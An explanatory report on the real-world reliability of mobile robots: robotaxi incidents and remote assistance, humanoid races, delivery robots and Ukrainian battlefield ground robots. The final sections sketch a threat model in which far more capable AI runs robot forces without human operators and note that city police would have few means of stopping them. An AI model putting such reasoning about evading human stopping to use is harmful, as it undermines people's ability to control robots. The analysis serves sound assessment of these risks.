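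Robots do worse when they have to follow spoken-style directions, such as "go past the meeting room and stop at the second pillar", instead of a route on a map. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), the best of three systems stopped within 1.5 m of the target in 60 of its 100 trials, 80 of which were indoors. *From Routes to Steps* (2026) reports success in 19 of 33 trials with a four-legged robot. *Navigent* (2026) reports success in 27 of 30, but several of its tasks only asked the robot to approach an object such as a chair or a bin. Robots therefore still can't reliably find their way around an unfamiliar building from a description.

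The longest record of a robot finding its own way comes from Mars, which has no pedestrians or doors. People on Earth still set the goals for NASA's Perseverance rover, but it has used its onboard navigation for about 90% of 32.1 km of driving, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

### Which obstacles still stop them?

A good legged robot can now routinely handle gravel, moderate slopes, kerbs and ordinary stairs, as long as its planner has found them. It can also routinely keep track of its position in a place with a recent map. Wheeled robots can handle the same gravel and slopes, but almost all of them still can't climb stairs.

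Going down is harder to plan than going up, because the ground beyond an edge is out of view. From 3 m away, a sensor 70 cm above the ground can measure only the top 12 cm of the far side of a hole half a metre wide, so a shallow ditch and a deep shaft look the same. The same sensor can't measure the steps of a typical descending staircase until it is about 1.1 m from the edge. Team CERBERUS's software kept possible paths across such gaps in its plans, but didn't send the robot along them until it had found ground underneath. This cautious approach usually works, but the robot has to walk up to the edge to find out whether there is ground below.

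Robots have handled tall grass, warning signs, dense crowds and kilometres of mountain trail in demonstrations, but not yet in everyday use. Progress on these may be fast, because much of it depends on vision-language models, and the models ROAM and PIVOT used are already old.

Slippery and soft ground is a harder problem to solve. In a long off-road test in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), five of eight interventions were needed because the robot's tyres couldn't grip wet ground. Different tyres might have prevented them, but changing the route software wouldn't help a robot that has to cross the wet patch. Deep mud, loose sand and thin ice are also hard to judge by sight. Miki and colleagues' walking program can often recover after a foot sinks or slides, but information about the slip doesn't reach the language model that rates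 the risks.

Dense undergrowth still stops most robots too. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), which covers five campaigns in Finland, the UK and Switzerland, calls it the main challenge for robots in natural environments. Grass in the harder plots of *DigiForest*'s test site was about 60 cm high, roughly as tall as the robot. Even if the software correctly classifies such plants as soft, they can hide a ditch or wrap around a leg.

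Closed doors and gates stop any robot without an arm, and many robots with one. On Jiao and colleagues' route, the remaining interventions were at a closed gate in a fence, a fallen branch and a mannequin. Stopping at the mannequin was right, but a person would have opened the gate and stepped over the branch.

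## How often do robots fail or need help outside the laboratory?

When a closed gate or a fallen branch stops a robot in commercial service, a person usually comes to clear the way or answers a request for help over a radio link, and the robot can continue its trip. A robot's record therefore depends partly on the people who support it. Companies readily publish delivery counts and finishing times but are less willing to publish how often people had to help.

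### Long jobs and long shifts

If each step of a delivery works 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step delivery succeeds about 82% of the time and a 100-step delivery about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). For the 100-step delivery to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to work 99.99% of the time.

Recovering from mistakes is often easier than avoiding them. Suppose the robot notices nine in ten of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 99% chance of success. Only about 0.11% of steps then fail for good, and the 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time, even though the robot is no better at any single attempt. This works only for mistakes that leave things much as they were, such as dropping a box, and not for those that can't be undone, such as dropping an egg.

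For a machine that works all day, engineers also calculate availability, the share of time it is fit to work:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + repair time)

A robot that runs for 20 hours between failures and takes two hours to repair has an availability of 91%, since it works 20 of every 22 hours. If nobody can reach it until the next day and each repair takes 20 hours as a result, its availability drops to 50%. In a fleet of 100 such robots with two-hour repairs, about nine are out of order at any moment, enough to keep nine technicians constantly busy.

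Repairs reduce a robot's working time more when it charges faster. Agility's Digit 4 needs ten hours of charging for every 20 hours of work, so adding a two-hour repair to each cycle would cut its working day from 16 hours to 15. Digit 5 is supposed to need only two hours of charging for the same work, and the same repair would cut its working day from 21.8 hours to 20. To work more than 20 hours a day, as Agility promises, Digit 5 would therefore have to average less than two hours of repairs for every 20 hours of work.

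### Two half-marathons in Beijing

Races provide some of the few public counts of how many robots break down. In April 2025, 20 teams entered humanoids in a half-marathon in Beijing, and six finished, according to ECNS (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took two hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025) reports that the winner fell at the 15 km mark and that a Unitree robot dropped out after stumbling early.

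People helped the robots throughout. According to Global Times, Tiangong Ultra's team changed its battery three times, and the robot followed wireless guidance instead of being steered with a handheld remote. The rules let teams change batteries or send in a backup robot, subject to a ten-minute penalty (TechNode, 2025). So a team could finish without any one robot running the whole way.

A year later, a robot called Lightning, made by the Chinese smartphone company Honor, won the half marathon in 50:26 while steering itself, faster than the human record of 57:20. Another Lightning crossed the line first, in 48:19, but a person was controlling it remotely. The rules multiply remote-controlled times by 1.2, so its official time was about 57:59. Tao, Chen and Niu (2026) report in *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* that 47 of 102 teams finished, 18 with autonomous robots and 29 with remote-controlled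 ones.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 102 |
| Finished | 6 (30%) | 47 (46%) |
| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Average distance per race-ending failure | 18 km | 27 km |

The last row is a rough estimate that assumes failures occur at random along the course. If a share s of the teams finishes a course of length D, the average distance between race-ending failures is D/ln(1/s). This estimated distance grew by about half, while the winning speed more than tripled.

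The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 robots, because the field was five times as large and included many newcomers. Teams that were too slow also count as failures. But the time limit was three hours and 40 minutes, so robots only had to average 5.8 km/h, a brisk walking pace. More than half the teams failed to do so, even though they could change batteries on the way.

Remote control seems to have made little difference to a team's chances. The organizers said about 40% of teams, or about 41, navigated autonomously. If so, 44% of the autonomous teams finished, compared with 48% of the others. This suggests that most failures came from falls, heat or broken parts rather than getting lost. The evidence is weak, though, because the strongest teams may have chosen autonomy.

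The Associated Press's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that one robot fell flat at the start line and another bumped into a barrier. Much of the improvement since 2025 came from better cooling and faster battery changes. According to People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026), teams lowered joint temperatures from 70–80 °C to about 60 °C. They also cut the time for a battery change to under ten seconds, when it had previously taken several minutes and required a restart. One developer, Yobotics, had run its robot over a half-marathon every day since March.

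Robots ran in lanes separate from the human runners, and more than 70 teams joined a full-scale overnight rehearsal a week earlier. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) says the rehearsal covered everything from route navigation to emergency response. The course still included slopes, tight turns and obstacle zones, Digitimes reports. The race is good evidence that a humanoid's legs, motors and cooling can survive an hour of hard running, but much weaker evidence about how it would do on an unfamiliar street. It also didn't test the handling of objects, as TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* points out.

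### Robotaxis rarely crash

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with no driver on board, provide the best evidence of how mobile robots perform in public. The American company Waymo had about 3,000 of them in February 2026. By November it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and providing over half a million trips a week (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had driven more than 190 million km without a safety driver by April (Singh, *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*).

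Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about three such crashes, where human drivers would be expected to have 58. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would over the same distance.

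Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it has to file with the federal regulator, and outsiders can download and check the data. The comparison may understate Waymo's advantage in serious crashes, because many human crashes are never reported to the police and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries. However, the human figures cover only ordinary streets, so they are a poor guide to freeways. A separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

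This is a very good safety record, but it leaves out most of the occasions when a car needed help, because a robotaxi that stops in the middle of a junction and waits hasn't crashed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous cars generally stop and ask a person for help when they are unsure what to do. This keeps the crash rate low but creates work for the people who respond.

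### Seventy people for three thousand cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. A car sends a question, an agent answers, and the car's software can accept or reject the advice.

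Waymo told Congress that some American remote-assistance staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but that they had never done so outside training (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*). Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request remote help. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American companies, and all refused to answer (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). The number of staff gives only an upper limit on the rate. Waymo had 70 agents on duty at all times, who together worked 11,760 hours a week, while its cars drove about four million miles a week. If each request took a minute and the agents never had a break, they could handle one request for every six miles of driving. If they were busy a tenth of the time,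 which the published figures also allow, the rate would be one request for every 57 miles.

The radio link delays messages by about 150 milliseconds each way for agents in the United States and 250 for agents abroad. A car at 50 km/h travels 3.5 m in 250 milliseconds. The delay would matter a lot if the agents were steering, but it matters little when they are confirming whether a traffic light is out while the car is stationary.

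Wrong answers from remote agents are harder to guard against than slow ones. All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

### What happens when every car asks at once?

One agent can look after 43 cars only because the cars rarely need help at the same moment. Suppose 70 agents each take a minute to answer a request. If 20 requests arrive per minute, almost nobody waits. If the rate rises to 100 per minute, the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait almost nine more minutes.

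On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but occasionally request confirmation from a person. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but that the outage caused a spike in requests and delayed the responses. Cars waited in the road for answers. The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have been unable to send requests.

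City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). That is roughly one long stoppage for every four or five dark traffic signals crossed, though some of the cars were probably just stuck in traffic. The city's transport authority reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis (SFCTA, 2026), but this figure probably counts stoppages, and a car can stop more than once.

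In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and move a Waymo car by hand. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is reasonable, since most of the cars could evidently cross dark junctions, but the software also contributed by requesting confirmation too readily. In a regional blackout, Waymo can now instruct the whole fleet to cross dark junctions without confirmation. The company declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

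On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. They seem to have lost their link to the company altogether. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports no injuries, but says local media described passengers trapped for nearly two hours. The doors opened, but some people were afraid to get out into heavy traffic.

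The police gave no details of the "system failure". iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary published 100 days later, attributes it to a loss of communication with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety rule that made each car stop where it was. It also reports that other vehicles rear-ended some of the stopped cars and that the emergency buttons inside brought no effective help. In July, most of the fleet was still under covers in car parks.

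Stopping is sensible when a single car on a quiet street cannot work out how to proceed, but not when 100 cars do it on a ring road. American companies often design their cars to pull off the road if they lose the link to remote help, which is better if the car can find a place to do so without advice. A draft Chinese standard completed in June goes further and would require cars to handle the situation safely on their own when remote help is unavailable. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China began issuing robotaxi permits again in July, after a suspension of several months.

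Ordinary traffic can also stop many cars together. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic jams around the Presidio, a large park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, as ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports. An electric car in a traffic jam keeps using energy for its computers and sensors, as a humanoid does when it stands still. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Human drivers took a while to realize that the cars in front of them weren't going to move.

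These incidents show why an average failure rate can be misleading. If 1,000 cars are each out of order 1% of the time, and their failures are independent, about ten will be out of order at any moment, and almost never as many as 100. But cars in one fleet share software, a mobile network, remote staff and often the same weather, so one cause can stop a large part of the fleet at once, which is far more than a repair crew sized for ten breakdowns can handle.

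### Floods, roadworks and police officers

A robotaxi can also fail by driving on when it should stop. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, drove into a flooded road, and the water swept it into a creek. According to the recall notice, as reported in Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), the car had detected the flood, slowed down and driven on. The sensors had therefore worked, and the error was in judging whether the car could get through.

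Waymo recalled 3,791 cars to change their software. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that every affected car received an interim update while the company worked on a full remedy. Waymo also tightened its limits on the weather its cars may drive in. But in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

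Roadworks have been a more persistent problem. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones, and it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such cases. It resumed after changing the software. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were weaving across Interstate 280 to slow traffic.

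California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety", and the company suspended freeway rides in every other market. Waymo said the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Nine days after the ban, there was another recall, which covered closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

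Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that such cases are hard because driving is partly a social activity. A human driver who has never seen a police car zigzag across a freeway will usually guess that they should stay behind it. Robotaxi software may fail to do so unless its makers anticipated the situation or trained it on something similar.

A software update can apply the lessons from one vehicle's mistakes to the whole fleet, while a human driver learns only from personal mistakes. This probably explains part of Waymo's crash record. But the November incidents happened after Waymo had updated its software for the same type of problem, so a fix for known cases doesn't necessarily cover new ones.

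### Someone to shut the door

A Waymo car won't move if a passenger leaves a door slightly open, and remote staff can't close it, so the company pays someone nearby to shut it. Jacobs reports in *Robotaxis can drive themselves, but still pay humans $20* that tow-truck operators in Los Angeles get about $22 to $24 for closing a door and $60 to $80 for a tow. One operator receives up to three calls a week, some for doors and some for cars that ran out of power before reaching a charger.

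Another operator says that her drivers can spend between ten minutes and an hour looking for the car. In the availability formula, repair time starts when the robot stops working, so a five-second job can count as an hour of repair time. Waymo says door problems are not too common, and a motorized door would solve this one. Someone would still have to fix other small mechanical faults by hand, such as a jammed seat belt.

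A fleet of robots with arms could in principle do such jobs for one another, but the robots would have to find a stranded car, reach it and work on it reliably. Records of robots at work are much less extensive than those of robotaxis.

### Parcels, pharmacy boxes and socks

Delivery robots have completed many trips on university campuses, but the number of deliveries doesn't measure how often robots need help. If 1% of the roughly 1,500 daily deliveries at Ohio State University ended with a stuck robot, someone would have to rescue 15 robots a day, yet the yearly number of completed deliveries would still be large. A small robot stuck on a pavement causes less trouble than a car stuck in a junction, which may be why such rescues attract less attention.

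At 40 seconds per box, Galbot's warehouse robot handles 90 boxes an hour, or 720 in an eight-hour shift. If it picked 99% of them correctly, a person would have to sort out about seven boxes per shift. At 99.9%, the average would be less than one, and the robot would need no help in about half of its shifts. This difference may matter more to the owner than doubling the speed, because it determines how often someone has to come.

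Household tasks are harder. Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded 52% of the time on Benjie Holson's "Humanoid Olympics", a set of everyday tasks. At that rate, it would complete three such tasks in a row only 14% of the time. If it could retry after each failure, it would need an average of 1.9 attempts per task. The robot takes four to ten times as long as a person when both succeed first time. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, retries would raise that to about eight to 19 times.

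The robot also needed a lot of preparation for each task. Understanding AI reports that people guided it through 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, to teach it to turn a sock inside out. The 52% covers only tasks the robot had practised, and its success rate on an unpractised task would presumably be lower.

In January 2026, Holson published a harder list of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solution to any of them. Meanwhile, robots became much better athletes. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, one ran 100 m in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human. The best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Running and dancing are easier to learn because, as the robotics executive Brian Machado put it, "the floor doesn't do anything", whereas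 a sock changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

Roboticists disagree about how much the length of a job matters. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, thinks companies need only make robots reliable at tasks of five to ten minutes, and that general-purpose AI will combine those tasks into longer jobs. *Understanding AI* is less sure, because people often change their plans in response to what they learn while working.

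The arithmetic gives some support to Gervet. If a robot spends an hour on twelve five-minute tasks, and each succeeds 95% of the time, all twelve will succeed 54% of the time. If the planning software detected every failure and retried the task once, that figure would rise to 97%. A better planner could therefore make up for much of the unreliability of the hands, but only if it can detect their failures and those failures haven't broken anything.

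### Reading a success rate

Suppose a company sends out 100 parcels by robot and 98 arrive. Remote staff answered questions during ten of the successful trips, and someone walked out to free the robot on three other successful trips. The company can truthfully report a success rate of 98%, which is what customers care about, but only 85 parcels arrived without help, and that figure is the relevant one for judging what the robots could do without people. The kind of help also matters. An instruction to a whole fleet may replace thousands of answers from remote staff, as in Waymo's new procedure for blackouts, but it can't replace the people who moved the 63 stranded cars.

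A success rate also depends on which trips the robots attempt. When Waymo suspends service to keep its cars off flooded roads or out of freeway construction zones, its record improves even if the cars drive no better than before. This is good safety practice, but the resulting figures describe the cars' performance only within limits that people set.

Small trials are a further problem because a perfect score may be luck. If a robot completes n trips without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. At any higher rate, a run with no failures would be less than 5% likely. The four-legged robot that completed all 20 of its trips in a mine could therefore still fail on about one trip in seven. To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 trips, its makers would need about 3,000 trips in a row without a failure. Waymo's fleet makes that many trips in an hour,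 but a research team running one robot eight times a day would need about a year.

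## How do robots fare when people try to stop them?

The war in Ukraine is now the main evidence on how mobile robots fare against determined opponents, because soldiers on both sides try to destroy each other's robots every day. The ground robots there are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles that soldiers drive by video link from several kilometres away. Almost all the published figures come from the Ukrainian military or its suppliers, which have reasons to report success, and outsiders can check few of these figures.

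### Supply runs, rescues and some fighting

Drones have made a strip about 30 km wide along the front in Ukraine too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, and ground robots now carry supplies into it. The BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops* describes a supply run near the city of Pokrovsk in late 2025. A van took a tracked robot, which can carry about 200 kg, closer to the front to save the robot's battery. Two soldiers rolled it out in the dark, and an operator several kilometres away drove it to its destination.

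Ukraine's defence ministry counted 31,398 robot missions in October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). In January the figure was 7,511. Units earn points for each successful mission and can exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to log every success. The ministry says it verifies the results. But the count leaves out failed missions, so it doesn't show how often robots fail.

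Some units now depend on robots for most of their supplies. Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) says the defence ministry wants robots to take over all frontline supply this year. But European Security & Defence's *The Emerging Role of UGVs* (2026) puts ground robots' cargo at only about 0.2% of the 8 million tonnes that Russia moved for its forces in 2024. Trucks carry nearly all supplies, and robots cover the last stretch, where trucks can't go.

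Robots also bring back wounded soldiers. The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots carry out all its battlefield evacuations, but UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that they carry out no more than 0.3% of all medical evacuations. Both figures could be right if most other units still rely on people.

Fighting makes up only 2% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks. The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald reported more than 9,000 armed robot missions across the whole Ukrainian army in one month, but this is probably a mistake, because Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported a similar number for March 2026 that appears to include supply and evacuation missions.

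Armed robots have had some successes. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had helped capture a Russian position, and a Ukrainian unit told the news agency AFP that it had carried out more than 100 robot attacks (South China Morning Post's *Ukraine robot combat unit says it launched over 100 attacks*). But Russian sources say that drones destroyed all 28 robots in the largest reported attack, near Lyman in October 2026. Neither the number nor the outcome is confirmed (Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?*, 2026).

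Holding ground is harder for robots than attacking it. In the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026*, Ukrainian officers say one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in 2025, but people serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours. Deccan Herald reports that most ground robots used in attacks last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them.

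### How many trips does a robot survive?

A Ukrainian commander said in August 2026 that ground robots near Kupiansk lasted three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 (Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). If a robot has the same chance q of being lost on each mission, it lasts 1/q missions on average, so these figures imply that q rose from about 7% to about 30%.

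Other officers describe even worse odds. One told the BBC that only one robot in three reached Pokrovsk. Another said that in some conditions only one in five arrives, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research centre.

| Place and source | Reported figure | Implied failures per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Kupiansk, earlier (Mukhina) | 12–15 missions per robot | 7–8 |
| Kupiansk, August 2026 (Mukhina) | 3–4 missions per robot | 25–33 |
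| Pokrovsk, late 2025 (BBC) | 1 in 3 arrives | 67 |
| "Some conditions" (Lowy Institute) | 4 in 5 don't arrive | 80 |

The Kupiansk rows count lost robots, while the other two count robots that didn't arrive, some of which crews may have recovered later.

These figures can't be typical of the whole front. If every robot lasted four missions, Ukraine would have lost about 7,800 robots in October's 31,398 missions. According to Euromaidan Press (2026), a former defence minister said the country would acquire 25,000 in the first half of 2026, or about 4,200 a month. Unless purchases have since risen sharply or units are using up their stocks, the average robot must complete at least seven or eight missions. The manufacturer DevDroid is more optimistic, estimating that its customers have lost 10 to 15% of its robots in battle and repaired and reused many of those (Newswav's *Ukraine's land robots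 are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*). But that is a share of robots sold, which doesn't measure the risk per trip, and DevDroid has an interest in reporting a low number.

Counts of Russian losses don't agree either. Ukraine's defence ministry says its forces destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, with a peak of 511 in August (Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026)). But the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 for the whole war since 2022 (Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026)). Different rules for counting damaged robots may explain part of the gap.

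Drones made all 4,073 of those hits, according to the ministry. Russian drones destroy most of the ground robots that Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. So in this war, a robot is usually stopped by another robot that a person is steering.

### Mud, flat batteries and lost signals

Many robots get stuck or break down before anyone shoots at them. Ukraine's heavy black soil clogs wheels and tracks after rain. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine's black soil*, a commander named Nazar says that many models pass their tests and then fail on their first combat mission, partly because real routes are longer and the electronics overheat. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that infantry can climb, jump and wade past obstacles that stop these machines.

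Mud also drains batteries. One crew of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade uses a robot that should travel 20 km on a charge, according to the manual. Its operator told Frontliner (*Supply shortages and drone threats*) that in deep mud and snow a charge lasts only one way, and that the crew can wait six to eight hours to recharge. The crew would carry more if it had more batteries.

Even without jamming, robots can lose radio contact because hills and buildings block signals. Bidochko reports that many early ground robots were designed for a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes through the danger zone now run 15 to 20 km. Crews switch between radio, the Starlink satellite network, aerial relays and fibre-optic cable. Jamming can't affect a cable, but it limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion can cut it.

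A company commander named Eugene told CEPA, a Washington policy institute, about guiding a robot that carried a wounded soldier for 1.7 km while its Starlink connection kept dropping. The trip took two and a half hours, an average of 0.7 km/h. Eugene thinks 95 of 100 such missions would fail.

### Why does an opponent make these limits worse?

An opponent can choose where to put an obstacle, including on a road that a robot has to use. Eugene's sector had only two usable roads, and Russian drones patrolled both. A robot may easily cross 19 km of a 20 km route but fail every time at the one place where someone has laid mines.

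Delay also becomes dangerous, so mud or a weak signal that would only make a robot late in peacetime can get it destroyed in war. Suppose an opponent has a 10% chance of destroying a robot in each hour of its trip. The robot would survive a one-hour trip 90% of the time, a five-hour trip 59% of the time and a 12-hour trip 28% of the time. Real trips are often this long. The Lowy Institute reports that one robot made 18 supply trips in a month and was on the move for 88.5 hours, almost five hours per trip. In March 2026, an evacuation robot near Pokrovsk took 12 hours to travel about 12 km each way. A drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the wounded soldier survived.

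A robotaxi can stop and wait for help, but a robot that stops near the front is an easy target, and so is the person who comes to free it. Soldiers of the 33rd Mechanized Brigade walk several kilometres under the threat of drones to recover their robots. Enemy action reduces a robot's availability both by making it fail more often and by making repairs take longer.

A robot also depends on places an opponent can look for, such as the charger, the workshop, the unloading point and the operator's shelter. Satellite links are another dependency. According to Bidochko, Russia has used dedicated equipment since mid-2026 to jam the frequencies that Ukraine's Starlink terminals need. The jamming is mainly aimed at drones far behind the front, but it also affects ground robots that share the network.

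### Drones in the air, crews on the ground

Flying drones avoid mud and craters, and heavy ones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some forward positions. But a large Ukrainian delivery drone can carry only about 10 kg, according to CEPA. A Ukrainian soldier told the news site Meduza (2025) that aerial drones can't fly in rain and perform poorly in low light. The soldier added that a ground robot can wait out 15 minutes of jamming. A hovering drone uses up its battery while it waits.

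Drones also need crews within range, and those crews need food, batteries and a way out. The German broadcaster DW interviewed a drone pilot near Myrnohrad, a town next to Pokrovsk, as Russian forces closed in. In July, supplies still arrived daily. From mid-August, pilots had to walk 12 km to leave their positions, and by September the distance was 30 km. They stayed in position for 30 to 40 days at a time, and many refused to go to the outskirts, where Russian troops could surround them. An army can reduce the number of drones it faces by cutting off the people who launch them.

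Onboard autonomy has changed this less than one might expect. Bidochko quotes the head of Ark Robotics, who estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous, and says each additional drone generally still needs another operator. Most so-called autonomous systems follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles while a person makes the important decisions. Some ground robots also have software that points out possible targets to the operator.

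In November 2026, a Ukrainian regiment announced that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 km on a combat mission without an operator intervening, UA.News reports. Operators still watched for mines and drones. Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser sensor to make a 3D model, much as Matsuzawa and colleagues mapped their course in Tsukuba. Driving from such a model could help a great deal when the control link fails, but an opponent can change the route after the scan.

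### Cheap enough to lose

A robot that fails two times out of three would be useless to a courier firm, but an army can keep sending more. If each robot has a one-in-three chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n robots succeeds is

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

which is 87% for five robots. On average, it takes three robots to make one delivery. Eugene's unit pays about $10,000 for each, so if the two that fail are beyond recovery, 200 kg of supplies costs about $20,000 in lost machines. That is absurdly expensive as freight and cheap compared with a soldier's life.

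One Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch the soldier, but the seventh completed a 64 km mission and brought the soldier back alive, Bidochko reports. Sending more robots made up for those lost on the way in, but it couldn't have made up for losing one on the way back with the soldier aboard. Extra robots also help less if the same jamming or flooded track stops them all.

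Both sides keep adapting. CEPA reports that Eugene's unit takes about a week to modify each new robot for the front, and that it has built one with a hook to tow back stranded machines. According to the Modern War Institute, workshops in Ukrainian brigades repair robots within hours and change their radio settings when Russian jamming changes. Russian crews are improving too, which is presumably why robots near Kupiansk now last a quarter as long as they once did. Although rising losses made each trip more expensive, Ukraine's monthly missions more than quadrupled between January and October 2026.

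Ukraine can accept such losses because the alternative is to send people. According to Bidochko, the Ukrainian General Staff estimated in a 2024 model that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30%. The Modern War Institute describes the 30% as a reduction already achieved, but Bidochko's account is more specific, so the figure is probably a forecast.

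### Who keeps the robots going?

Several people support each robot. On the night that CEPA describes, one soldier drove the van, one steered the robot, another navigated, a commander oversaw the mission, and soldiers at the front came out of a dugout to unload. Ukrainian brigades also keep workshops of 10 to 12 people for their uncrewed systems. More than 200 Ukrainian manufacturers supply the robots, and by mid-2026 seven private schools were officially certified to train operators. Training can take only a few days, as it did for the 33rd Mechanized Brigade's 54-year-old operator.

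RAND concludes that ground robots don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. A rough calculation suggests they may also save some labour. If the robot that made 18 trips in a month carried 200 kg each time, it delivered 3.6 tonnes. Soldiers carrying 20 kg at a time would need 180 trips on foot to deliver that much. With two operators, the robot's 88.5 hours of driving come to 177 hours of work, or about one hour per 20 kg. A soldier would take longer than that to walk several kilometres to a position and back. But the calculation leaves out the work of the van crew, the mechanics and everyone who made the robot.

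### What would a more capable AI change?

The war in Ukraine tests teleoperated robots supported by an army, a government and an industry. It is much weaker evidence about a force run by far more capable AI, which might drive every robot without a communications link or a human operator, plan routes for thousands of them together, and adapt in hours instead of weeks. The war provides almost no data on any of this because so few autonomous robots are in combat. Better software still wouldn't make black soil firmer or recharge a battery in the field, and people or machines would have to do the work of the van crews and mechanics.

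Loss rates depend as much on the opponents as on the robots. Russia and Ukraine have spent years building drone forces and watch almost everything that moves near the front. Police in an unprepared city would have far fewer means of stopping a robot, so robots elsewhere may be lost much less often than at Pokrovsk. Losses may also be higher than at Pokrovsk, because a country could use heavier weapons against robots with no people nearby.

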